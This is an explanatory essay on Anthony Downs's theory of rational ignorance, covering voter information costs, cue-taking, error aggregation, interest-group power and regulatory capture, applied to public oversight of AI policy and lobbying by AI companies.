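# Rational Ignorance and Public Oversight of AI Policy

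## Downs's argument that most voters have little reason to become informed

Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because the expected benefit of learning doesn't justify the time and effort. It is an economic idea best known for its use in politics. Most citizens of large democracies know little about what their governments do. The theory attributes this to the time learning takes and the fact that a single vote almost never changes who wins, rather than to laziness or stupidity. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to explain why the public follows AI policy so little and why AI companies have so much say in it. Few cite Anthony Downs, the economist who worked out the argument. More reach his premise through Mancur Olson's work on interest groups, George Stigler's on regulation or Bryan Caplan's on voters' mistaken beliefs.

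### Downs and his model

Downs (1930–2021) developed the argument in his doctoral dissertation at Stanford, under the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to Grofman (2008), in *Anthony Downs (1930‐ )*, he came to the topic partly by accident and nearly wrote about the political economy of expressways instead. He published the dissertation unchanged as *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and in April of that year he summarized its main points in an article, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He spent much of his later career on housing, bureaucracy and traffic. In an obituary, *Anthony Downs (1930–2021)*, Munger (2022) recalls a young academic who knew that later work and was surprised to learn that Downs had "another book". Grofman notes that many political scientists know the book mainly for the idea that rational voters should not bother to vote. It is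 also famous for its account of how two parties converge on the middle of the electorate. Looking back in 1993, Downs thought the book's treatment of information costs was perhaps its most important contribution.

In Downs's model, parties are teams of people who want office for the income, prestige and power it brings, and they choose whatever policies will win votes. Citizens vote for the party they expect to benefit them most, counting everything from policed streets to clean water. Everyone behaves rationally, by which Downs means that they pursue their goals, whatever those are, without wasting resources. He says explicitly that he does not mean "logical" or "unemotional". When he calls ignorance rational, he is claiming that a person with ordinary goals and limited time loses nothing by it, not that it is admirable.

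A voter's stake in an election is the party differential (B), which is how much better off the voter would be under one party than under the other. To calculate B properly, the voter would have to find every area in which the parties would act differently, judge how each difference would affect them, and add up the results. Downs concedes that nobody does this, and that voters instead estimate B from the few areas where the difference is big enough to notice. If the estimate is below some threshold, they do not care who governs.

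### What one more fact costs and returns

People pick up some political knowledge without special effort, from talking with colleagues and friends or from the radio on the drive to work. Downs calls this free information. He leaves it out of the calculation because people would spend that time the same way whether or not there was an election. He asks how much a citizen should learn beyond it.

Downs applies the ordinary economic rule that an action is worth taking if its marginal return exceeds its marginal cost. Even a free fact takes time to absorb, so the marginal cost of learning one more is whatever else the citizen could have done with that time. The marginal return is how much the fact improves a decision, which for a voter means a better chance of supporting the party that would serve them best.

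Voting correctly benefits a voter only if that one vote decides the election. Otherwise the same party wins either way, and the voter "might as well have voted 'incorrectly'", as Downs puts it. In a large electorate the chance of casting the decisive vote is tiny, so the return from learning is tiny too, and Downs holds that this is true however much the voter stands to lose if the wrong party wins. He concludes that it is irrational for most citizens to acquire political information in order to vote, a conclusion he calls startling. He sees their ignorance as a reasonable response to life in a large democracy rather than a sign of "unpatriotic apathy".

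The article makes this argument in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. A self-interested voter should learn more only if

p × B × g > cost of learning

where p is the probability that the vote is decisive, B is the party differential and g is the gain in the chance of choosing the better party. Someone who would pick the better party 60% of the time without study and 80% of the time after it has a g of 0.2. A loyal partisan who would vote the same way whatever they read has a g of zero.

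Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 10 million, that the better party is worth $10,000 to the voter, that g is 0.2, and that the necessary reading takes ten hours, which the voter values at $25 each. The return is $0.0002 and the cost is $250, more than a million times as much. The voter would need a 1 in 8 chance of deciding the election to break even.

The value of p in this example is, if anything, too high. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election, using state forecasts made a week beforehand. For each state, they multiplied the probability that a candidate would need that state to win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire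 or Colorado, and averaged 1 in 60 million nationally.

A vote is more likely to be decisive in a smaller election. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, cite estimates by Mulligan and Hunter based on very close contests among roughly 17,000 US House elections and 40,000 state legislative elections. A vote had about a 1 in 89,000 chance of being decisive in a House race and 1 in 15,000 in a state race. In the same example, those odds raise the return to about 2 cents and 13 cents. Even the 13 cents assumes that the outcome of a single state legislative race is worth $10,000 to the voter, which is hard to believe.

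### Why each citizen leaves the effort to others

Downs did not think this outcome was good for anyone. If most people knew which policies served them, and agreed, a government would have to follow those policies or lose office. But the benefit of a well-informed electorate is indivisible, meaning that it reaches every member of the majority, including those who stay uninformed. If the other voters are well informed, a citizen enjoys good government without reading anything, and if they are not, one citizen's reading cannot produce it. Either way the reading takes time and changes nothing, so each person leaves it to the others and nobody does it. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed but each does better by holding back.

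The book concludes from this that "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed," in a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) quotes on the site Cafe Hayek.

Governments usually get round such problems by compulsion. They tax everyone to pay for an army, since few would pay voluntarily for a defence they would enjoy anyway. Downs considers forcing citizens to become politically informed, but rejects the idea. He argues that it is hard to measure how well informed someone is, that nobody agrees on what citizens should know or how much, and that forcing people to study would probably make them more unhappy than the better government was worth. He observes that democracies go no further than making children take civics and history at school.

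Downs allows four reasons why a rational person might still become well informed. Some people enjoy being informed for its own sake. Some expect an election so close that their vote has a real chance of deciding it. Some want to influence how others vote, or to persuade the government to give their wishes more weight. Some need the knowledge to lobby for a particular policy. His argument does not apply to the person who enjoys politics or to the lobbyist, because their benefit from being informed does not depend on casting a decisive vote.

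### The altruistic voter

Downs's model allows for concern for other people, although this is not among the four reasons. He says that charity often benefits the giver, so acting for one's own greatest benefit need not mean being selfish. But the $10,000 in the example is what the election is worth to one person, while an election affects everybody.

The economist Aaron Edlin, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Noah Kaplan based a case for voting on this fact, and the same reasoning extends to learning. Suppose p is still 1 in 10 million and g is still 0.2, but 300 million people would each be $1,000 better off under the better party. The total at stake is then $300 billion, and the expected return on ten hours of reading is $6,000, nearly all of it going to strangers. The reading is worth its $250 cost to anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about 4%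 of their own.

A bigger electorate does not weaken the case. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of a decisive vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The proof covers elections that have a single level, with no electoral college, and whose result is not a foregone conclusion. Doubling the population roughly halves this chance but doubles the number of people who gain, so the two effects cancel.

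US presidential elections have more than one level, however, and there the result depends heavily on where the voter lives. Kaplow and Kominers note that in a number of states in 2008 the chance of a decisive vote was below 1 in a billion. Running the same example with different values of p gives:

| Voter in 2008 | p | Return to the voter alone (B = $10,000) | Return to 300 million people ($1,000 each) | Value placed on a stranger's dollar for learning to pay |
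|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest four states | 1 in 10 million | $0.0002 | $6,000 | about 4% |
| National average | 1 in 60 million | $0.00003 | $1,000 | 25% |
| Safest states | below 1 in 1 billion | below $0.000002 | below $60 | more than 100% |

In the safest states, even someone who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would do better to spend the ten hours on something else.

The other weak point is g. In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, the philosopher Gibbons defends the theory and cites Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman for the view that the altruistic case for voting holds only for a small, unusually knowledgeable group. He concludes that for most people learning still costs too much, even if voting does not. The numbers partly support him. If ten hours of reading improved a voter's judgement by 0.01 instead of 0.2, the return in the closest states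 would fall from $6,000 to $300, which is barely above the cost, and an altruist could put those hours to other good uses.

Very large stakes change almost nothing for the self-interested voter, since B would have to reach $12.5 billion before ten hours of study were worthwhile. Downs was right that the size of the loss makes no difference to that person, but it makes a great deal of difference to anyone with some concern for others. If the better party were worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, learning would be worthwhile in the closest states for anyone who valued a stranger's dollar at half a cent. So the higher the stakes, the more the claim that ignorance is reasonable depends on people being selfish, or on their doubting that study would improve their choice.

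B also measures only the difference between the parties, so an issue on which both would do the same thing adds nothing to B, even if millions of lives depend on it.

### The turnout puzzle

The same calculation is a problem for Downs's theory, because it implies that hardly anyone should vote, yet a great many people do. If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of securing $10,000, it is worth a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station. The political scientist Morris Fiorina called turnout the paradox that ate rational choice theory, a line that Grofman describes as partly tongue-in-cheek.

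William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed the usual fix in 1968, adding a term D for the satisfaction of voting itself, often described as citizen duty. People then vote if p × B + D exceeds the cost of voting. Kaplow and Kominers point out that because p is so small, D explains practically all of the decision to vote. They also note that in 2008 the chance of a decisive vote varied between states by orders of magnitude, while turnout varied far less.

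Somin (2006), in *Knowledge about Ignorance*, argues that voting can be rational even when becoming well informed is not. In a later essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), he explains that a modest sense of duty is enough to get people to vote, which takes little time, but not enough to get them to study the issues seriously, which takes a lot.

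The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, whom Somin was answering, rejects the whole approach. In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013), also in Cato Unbound, he argues that voters cannot have chosen to stay ignorant because of the low odds that their vote will decide an election if they have never thought about those odds. In a survey that Somin cites, 70% of American voters said that their individual vote "really matters". Voters also seem to feel well enough informed. Four months before the 2012 presidential election, 90% told the Pew Research Center that they already knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama, and 69% said so of Mitt Romney. Friedman thinks people stay ignorant because they believe politics is simple.

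Friedman is probably right that few voters ever calculate whether becoming informed is worth the effort, but this weakens Downs's argument less than it seems to, because incentives can shape behavior without conscious calculation. Gibbons points out that someone can be unaware of their own ignorance and still be responding, unconsciously, to the fact that learning takes a lot of effort and brings little benefit. Someone who buys a bad car soon finds out, but someone who votes badly gets the same government as everyone else and has no particular reason to read more next time. Read this way, Downs's formula describes the situation voters are in, so survey answers about whether a vote matters do not count for much against it.

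### Where technical subjects come in

Downs's argument is about political information in general. It applies to road repairs as well as to monetary policy, whether or not the subject is new, scientific or hard to follow. Difficulty matters only because harder subjects take more time and effort to learn. In a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's guide to *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs distinguishes a lack of information from ignorance. Someone who understands a country's monetary system but doesn't know the current interest rate needs only to look it up, while someone who doesn't understand the system must first learn how it works, which takes more time and effort.

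This extra cost hardly matters to the self-interested voter, for whom the cost of learning already exceeded the expected benefit by a factor of a million, but it does matter to the altruist. If a technical subject took a hundred hours to master instead of ten, the cost in the example would rise to $2,500. Even in the closest states, learning would then be worthwhile only for someone who valued a stranger's dollar at more than 42 cents.

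## Whether uninformed voters can still control policy

Downs's calculation applies to individual voters, but an electorate can know more than its members do. *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003) therefore divides rational ignorance into two claims. The weak version is that individual voters learn little or nothing about politics. The strong version is that, as a result, an election is no more likely than a coin toss to serve the majority's interests. The weak version could be true and the strong one false if voters can rely on better-informed people or if their mistakes cancel out.

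### Voting by cues

A cue is an easily obtained signal, such as a party label or an endorsement, that a voter uses in place of detailed knowledge. One cue in Downs's model is a party's ideology, meaning its picture of a good society and the main policies for creating it. Downs argued that many voters compare ideologies because comparing everything two parties would do takes far too long. This is rational as long as a party's ideology predicts what it does in office. Parties have a reason to act consistently with their ideologies, since voters will not support a party that has proved unreliable.

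Party labels are little help to voters when the parties have not taken sides. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing car insurance ballot measures, none of which lined up with either main party. Trial lawyers sponsored one, the insurance industry two, a legislator and an insurance executive another, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader the last, according to *The Times Poll* in the Los Angeles Times. Another Los Angeles Times report, *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, put campaign spending at more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it on the insurers' side.

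The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied these votes with an exit poll in a single city. He asked people what each measure would do and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on it. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurers' position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who also knew that position. On Nader's measure, the only one that passed, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, while people who knew neither the details nor the insurers' position were 49 points away from the well-informed. On the other four measures, the gap was at most 2.5 points for poorly informed voters who knew the insurers' position and between 8 and 35 points for those who didn't.

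The match was slightly less close than it looked. Lupia's scoring gave credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so some people who had skipped questions counted as well informed. Counting only the answers people gave, and deducting points for wrong ones, widens the gap for voters with the cue to between 3 and 8 points. The gap for voters without the cue is still much larger, at 11 to 36 points.

People can also vote like the well-informed without voting for what they want. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, compared people's votes with their stated preferences in an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008. The ballot measure would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025, and the utilities opposed it. Voters who knew about the utilities' opposition again voted like those who knew the basic facts.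 But neither group was more likely than people who knew neither to vote in line with their own views on renewable energy. Most people did so whatever they knew. Mismatches were much more common among supporters of renewable energy, who may have voted no out of caution about a complicated proposal. Some of these votes may not have been mistakes, since a person can favor renewable energy and still think a particular law is badly designed.

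Somin thinks political scientists have greatly overrated shortcuts. He argues that voters can learn from a party label what a candidate favors, but not whether it would work. Voters who follow an activist or an expert have to choose a good one, which takes the knowledge the shortcut was supposed to replace. Activists also gain status and income when the public takes their issue seriously, so they have a reason to exaggerate, and voters cannot tell how much to discount what they hear.

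Judging a government by its results is also difficult. Somin grants that voters can punish a failure that is large, visible and easy to attribute to particular leaders, and he counts this among democracy's main advantages over dictatorship. But the damage often appears only after the leaders responsible have left office, and people misjudge even conditions they live with. In 1992, American voters' average estimates of inflation and unemployment were about twice the true rates.

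In a two-party system, both parties may also avoid an issue that would cause them trouble. Voters who rely on party labels then have no cue on it, even if they care about it deeply. Somin says the first modern American parties kept slavery off the agenda in this way for about 25 years.

In his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), Lupia concluded that ballot measures reflect what a fully informed majority would want only when voters can take cues from enough credible participants. Otherwise, well-funded interests can manipulate the result. He and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins later modeled a voter who chooses between two options on the advice of a speaker who may be lying. In this model, described in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004), the voter follows the advice only if she thinks the speaker probably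 wants what she wants and might know something she doesn't. The advice helps her only if she is right about both. Penalties for lying, or a chance that someone will check the claim, can make up for a lack of trust.

They also tested this in a telephone survey of 1,464 people, some of whom heard that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending more on prisons. The host's view influenced people who believed that he was knowledgeable and that they usually agreed with him. Sharing his ideology mattered only because people who shared it tended to hold those two beliefs.

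An opponent's endorsement can be just as useful as a friend's. A driver who assumed that insurers wanted to protect their profits could vote against whatever they backed. This works only if the driver knows who is speaking and what they stand to gain. In 1988 the insurers also gave money to groups that looked like consumer organizations, and a voter who trusted that appearance would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

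### Whether mistakes cancel out

Even without cues, a large electorate might choose well because random errors cancel out. Suppose a million people vote, 1% of them know which option is better, and the rest guess at random. The 990,000 guesses will split almost evenly, typically leaving one side about 1,000 votes ahead. The 10,000 informed votes easily outweigh that lead, so the better option is practically certain to win. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation.

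Martinelli's model goes further, because it does not assume that anyone starts out well informed. Some of his voters are partisans who always support the same side. The others want whichever option is better but do not know which that is. Each of these voters can gather information, raising the chance of being right from 1/2 to 1/2 + x at a cost C(x). They keep gathering it until the cost of a little more accuracy equals the benefit, which is the chance of casting the decisive vote multiplied by the gain from the better outcome. As the electorate grows, that chance shrinks, so each voter learns less, as Downs predicted.

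The majority may still choose well, depending on how fast individual accuracy falls. If N people vote, the better side's expected lead is proportional to N times x, while the random variation in the result grows only with the square root of N. So the majority becomes more reliable as long as x shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Whether it does depends on the cost of the first small amount of learning:

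| Cost of accuracy, C(x) | What it means | Chance that a very large electorate chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|
| x | The first bit of accuracy costs as much as any other | 50% |
| x² | The first bit is cheap | About 74% |
| x³ | The first bit is cheaper still | Approaches 100% |

The 74% figure is based on the assumptions that there are hardly any partisans and that the better outcome is worth 1 to each voter, in the same units as the cost. With a cost of x³, increasing the number of voters from 101 to 1,001 lowers each voter's chance of being right from 58% to 53%, but it also lowers the majority's chance of being wrong from 4.7% to 2%.

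Downs held that voters gain too little from learning about politics to justify even trivial effort, which puts his voters in the first row of the table, where the election is a coin toss. Martinelli replies that people are exposed to some politics in daily life and that a little attention takes almost no effort. If this exposure alone makes each voter slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large enough electorate is almost certain to be right, even if no one studies the issues.

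That reply is reasonable for familiar subjects, but less so for a technical one, where a person may have to learn a lot before the news makes sense. The model also depends on voters responding to the tiny chance that their vote decides the election, and Martinelli acknowledges that the result would be much worse if they ignored that chance completely. When information is not free, large elections in the model are nearly always close to a tie, but real ones often are not.

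The most important assumption is that voters' errors are independent. If the 990,000 uninformed voters in the earlier example split 51% to 49% for the worse option, they would give it a lead of 19,800 votes, too many for the 10,000 informed voters to overcome. The worse option would still win if just over 50.5% of the uninformed voters chose it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that shared errors of this kind are normal. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he attributes them to "rational irrationality", in which voters keep comforting false beliefs because those beliefs do them no personal harm. A shopper who refuses to buy foreign goods pays higher prices as a result, but voting for a ban on them has almost no effect on what a voter pays, since the ban will pass or fail regardless of that one vote. Caplan thinks people relax their standards of evidence when a mistake won't hurt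 them, rather than knowingly believing falsehoods, and that many of them find the same mistakes attractive.

His main evidence is a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. The two groups differed in consistent directions, with the public more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and the differences remained after he adjusted for factors such as income and ideology. This is good evidence that the public's opinions are not random, but it shows that they are mistaken only to the extent that the economists were right.

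Somin reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that voters enjoy their errors. Many voters use the same shortcuts, so a misleading cue moves them all in the same direction. The two defenses of the uninformed voter therefore conflict, because the more people rely on a few common cues, the less their mistakes cancel. Somin adds that even if uninformed votes did cancel, the informed minority who then decided the election would differ from everyone else in income, age, race and ideology, and might want different policies.

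### Ignorance that people do not notice

Friedman, who objected that few voters ever think about the odds of casting a decisive vote, is one of several writers who call political ignorance radical rather than rational. They mean that people do not know what they are missing, so they never decide against learning it. Tom Hoffman, another of these writers, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in blaming a lack of purpose, arguing that people are occupied with work and family and rarely think about politics. Friedman and Anthony Evans conclude that incentives cannot cure such ignorance, because people do not look for facts they do not know exist.

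Gibbons argues that both accounts are true, often of the same person. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and does not look it up has ignored information they knew existed. But most people do not know the academic literature on the Lockean proviso, a philosophical condition on when someone may claim unowned things as property, because they have never heard of it. The two kinds of ignorance can overlap, since people also respond to incentives unconsciously.

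He also argues that incentives can reduce radical ignorance. If a government paid people to pass a civics test, even those who had never thought about the subject would realize from the offer that there was something to learn. But he thinks complexity limits what incentives can do. Money can get people to learn who represents them, but even a highly motivated person may fail to work out what a complicated policy will do. If so, it is much easier to teach voters which party supports a law than whether the law will work, which is the information Somin says a party label leaves out.

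### Cheaper learning and weightier votes

Chatbots reduce the cost of learning but don't change p. The lower cost makes no difference to a self-interested voter, because even one minute spent on a question costs about 42 cents at the $25 an hour used earlier, roughly 2,000 times the expected return. It could matter a lot to an altruist or to the voters in Martinelli's model.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues by either talking to a chatbot or searching the internet. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. From a separate survey of 2,499 people, the researchers estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information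 relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

Chatbots can inform people who use them, but in these trials they did no better than a search engine, which most voters already had. The trials also gave people a reason to ask. Outside an experiment, someone who is radically ignorant of a subject will not think to ask about it. And if millions of voters consult the same few models, they will share any errors in the answers, and shared errors do not cancel out across a large electorate.

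Citizens' assemblies increase the benefit of becoming informed by giving each member's opinion more weight. The organizers choose a small group of people by lot, brief them on a subject they might not have discovered themselves, and ask for recommendations. If a group of 60 is evenly divided, one member has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of tipping a vote, compared with 1 in 10 million for a voter in the closest states in 2008.

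Belgium held such a panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April and sent their recommendations to the government. The recommendations were only advisory, and EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023. The chance of 1 in 10 is thus a chance of changing a recommendation rather than a policy. A minister who ignores a panel's advice risks little at the next election unless other voters hear about it, and the panel gives them no new reason to follow the subject.

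## How voters' ignorance gives organised interests influence, and how this is applied to AI

Voters' ignorance alone does not explain why companies would get the policies they want, because a minister who can safely ignore a citizens' panel can ignore an industry just as safely. Downs provided the rest of the explanation in 1957.

Downs argued that if everyone knew everything relevant, nobody could change anyone else's vote, and a government seeking votes would give every citizen's preferences the same weight. Once some voters are unsure which party serves them best, other people can win them over with facts. These persuaders want a particular decision, so they offer only the facts that help their side, which Downs points out can work without anyone lying. Reaching uncertain voters costs money, so people with money can influence more votes than their own, and a party that wants to win has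 to give them more attention than it gives other citizens.

Parties also need to persuade voters, which takes television time, advertising and local organizers. They can get these by granting policy favors in return for campaign contributions, friendly newspaper coverage or influence over other voters. Some persuaders pose as representatives of the public, telling the government that voters want a policy while telling voters that they should want it. A government will discount such claims but can't dismiss them, because the persuaders may have convinced voters. Downs called lobbying "a highly rational response to the lack of perfect information," and he thought it was also rational for governments to give in to it.

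Lobbying takes much more knowledge than voting, because a voter only has to compare options that others have drawn up, while a lobbyist has to design a policy, answer opponents' arguments and recognize an acceptable compromise. Few people can do this in more than one or two areas, so each lobbyist has few competitors and a fair chance of making a difference. The people best able to do it are those who earn their living in the area. Nearly everyone earns money from one or two sources but spends it on many things. Downs therefore expected people to lobby as producers rather than as consumers. He also expected democratic governments to favor producers, for example with tariffs, even though the consumers of any product outnumber them.

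### Five firms against 260 million people

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the consumers don't band together. Each would rather leave the work to the others, as Downs's voters do. The problem is worse in large groups, because one member's share of the benefit is almost never large enough to justify paying for the whole effort, as it may be in a small group. Olson thought large groups organize mainly when they can offer members something outsiders don't get, such as insurance or a professional journal.

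Suppose a rule costs each of 260 million American adults $5 a year and the money goes to five AI companies. The companies would receive $1.3 billion a year, or $260 million each. An hour spent learning about the rule, at the $25 used earlier, would cost a voter five times the possible annual saving, even if that hour were certain to stop the rule. Now suppose a lobbying campaign costs $50 million. Any one of the companies could pay for all of it and expect to profit within a year if the campaign raised the chance of getting the rule by more than about 19 percentage points. The public could match the $50 million if every adult gave 19 cents, but no one person's 19 cents would make any difference, and collecting the money would probably cost more than it raised.

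The losses from AI policy may be much larger than $5. Someone whose job is at risk has good reason to care about the rules, but one person's effort still changes almost nothing. In such cases, Olson's argument about group size explains more than Downs's point about consumers, which depends on the loss being small. Some of the people with the most to lose are also already organized. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator carries dangers beyond capture by AI companies, because AI threatens established groups in education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, and these groups can lobby too.

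In 1971 the economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation, which he said is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He argued that established companies often want strict rules because these keep competitors out. Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most commentators on AI still use the term as Stigler did, while scholars of regulation also apply it to rules that an industry has weakened.

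### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper linked business's political success to salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote. When few voters care about an issue, newspapers have little reason to cover it and ambitious politicians gain little by mastering it. Legislators and reporters then defer to the people who know the subject, many of whom work in the industry. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. When voters do care about an issue, expertise and lobbying help business less, because a politician who sides with business can lose votes.

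The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that voters can hold a representative to account only if they know what the representative did, understand the issue and can judge whether the result was good. On technical subjects, voters usually can't meet these conditions. A politician whom voters can't hold to account is free to act against their interests, which makes the office more worth controlling for organised interests.

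*Digital privacy and the law* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2024) applies both accounts to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It cites a 2021 survey in which only 1% of Europeans chose digitalization as the European Parliament's top priority, the lowest share for any of 15 topics. In another study, people in several countries wanted an average of only about $8.50 a month to share their bank balance. Companies lobbied hard over the GDPR, which seems to have helped established firms at the expense of newcomers.

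This fits the theory but does not prove capture. A law that is expensive to comply with favors large companies no matter who writes it. If people really value their privacy at the price of a coffee or two a month, a law that protects it weakly may be close to what they want.

Voters can also care about an issue while knowing little about it. Many of the Californians who voted on car insurance in 1988 knew little about the measures, but they cared about their premiums and passed Nader's measure despite the insurers' spending. Quiet politics therefore depends more on voters' indifference than on their ignorance, although people can hardly care about a policy they don't know exists.

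### The race between policymakers and the industry

*Regulating AI*, by the Stanford economist Callander (2025), builds on Olson's account of interest groups. People can learn many of a new technology's effects on society only by using it. While policymakers wait to find out which rules are needed, the industry grows and gains political power, so they may no longer be able to adopt those rules once they know what they are. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

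He identifies four sources of an interest group's power:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or depend on it.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for it.
- **Money:** what it can spend on politics.
- **Coverage:** whether its voters live where they can affect election results.

A very valuable company can therefore have comparatively little political power. A data center that employs few people brings in few votes, however much it earns. Money can partly make up for the lack of votes. Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry used the wealth of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

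Callander also expects politics to influence the technology itself. The first successful companies can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Newcomers have reason to copy that approach rather than risk rules that put them at a disadvantage, so better alternatives may go untried.

His remedies aim to stop economic power from turning into political power. Legislators could give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes too strong to resist. They could also keep the wealthiest parts of the industry separate from those with many employees and a popular message. Companies might then reveal useful information about the technology as they lobbied against each other.

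A drawback of an independent agency is that whatever protects it from political pressure also protects it from voters. Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency. The race would take place even if voters were well informed, because at the start nobody knows which rules are right. Voters' inattention makes the race harder to win, since policymakers can ignore anyone whose vote doesn't depend on the issue.

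Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that AI's low salience among voters leaves policy to political elites and the technology lobby. To raise it, they say campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of human extinction. This strategy applies Culpepper's argument, and it could work without teaching the public much about AI policy.

### The same premise used against AI laws

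The law professor Gregory Dickinson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Olson, Stigler and the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that the public can't match an industry's political pressure because becoming informed and organizing take too much time, effort and money. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that if large companies have the money, the expertise and the strongest interest in the outcome, they will shape any law written specially for AI. They can present their own internal practices as the standard for responsible companies, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to meet it. Dickinson describes the alternative to the present law as "whatever Google might wish the law to be," and would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and other harms, which courts can adapt to new technology.

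Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the bill's language. The law contained vague definitions and exceptions that favored the industry, and it imposed costs that large companies could bear more easily than small ones. Dickinson grants that it also gave users meaningful new rights.

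The example supports Culpepper at least as well as Stigler. The threat of a public vote got California a privacy law it might not otherwise have had, but companies won favourable definitions and exceptions, which few voters would ever read. The example is as much a reason to watch the details of laws as a reason not to pass them.

An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, combines Stigler's theory with Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competitors. The essay compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists and established AI companies to the bootleggers. It argues that these companies can use sincere fears about AI to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals, and it recommends private governance through insurers and competing standard-setters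 instead.

Callander and Dickinson agree that organized companies can outweigh inattentive voters, but that doesn't establish what the companies want. If established companies want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, each new law is an opportunity for them, and Dickinson's caution makes sense. If they want to be left alone, the absence of a law may itself be a sign of capture, and his remedy would give them what they asked for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about rules that were missing, weak, or favored some goals too heavily over others.

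Callander hopes that a well-designed agency can resist the industry, while Dickinson expects courts to do better than agencies. But courts also have a collective action problem, because someone who has lost $5 has no more reason to sue than to lobby, unless a lawyer can combine millions of small claims into one case.

In Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, voters hold beliefs they find comforting, and these could be wrong in either direction. A small shareholder in a chip company might dismiss AI's risks because the shares are doing well, while someone who already dislikes large corporations might exaggerate them. The theory doesn't settle which error will be more common, but the 1996 survey Caplan relied on found the public more suspicious of markets than economists were, which suggests that voters might demand too much regulation of AI rather than too little. In Downs's account,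 voters' ignorance lets lobbyists influence policy, but in Caplan's, voters may push politicians toward bad policies without any lobbying.

### How companies influence AI policy

For their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They sorted the ways in which industry can influence policy into 15 kinds and counted how many interviewees mentioned each. The most common were:

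| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate toward some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence which research and researchers get attention | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to reveal to officials and what to withhold | 9 |

These are counts of what experts believed, not of how often each method worked. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only when it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, because companies sometimes give officials information they need.

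Later work describes some less obvious channels of influence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that the techniques companies develop for privacy, fairness and safety also give them influence over the law. For example, a company can offer regulators its own safety tests as a substitute for binding rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the most common kinds of capture involved shaping how people talk and think about AI, and violating existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

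All these methods can work on officials whether or not the public is paying attention. Voters' ignorance explains why an official who accepts a company's version of events runs little risk at the next election, but not why the official finds that version convincing.

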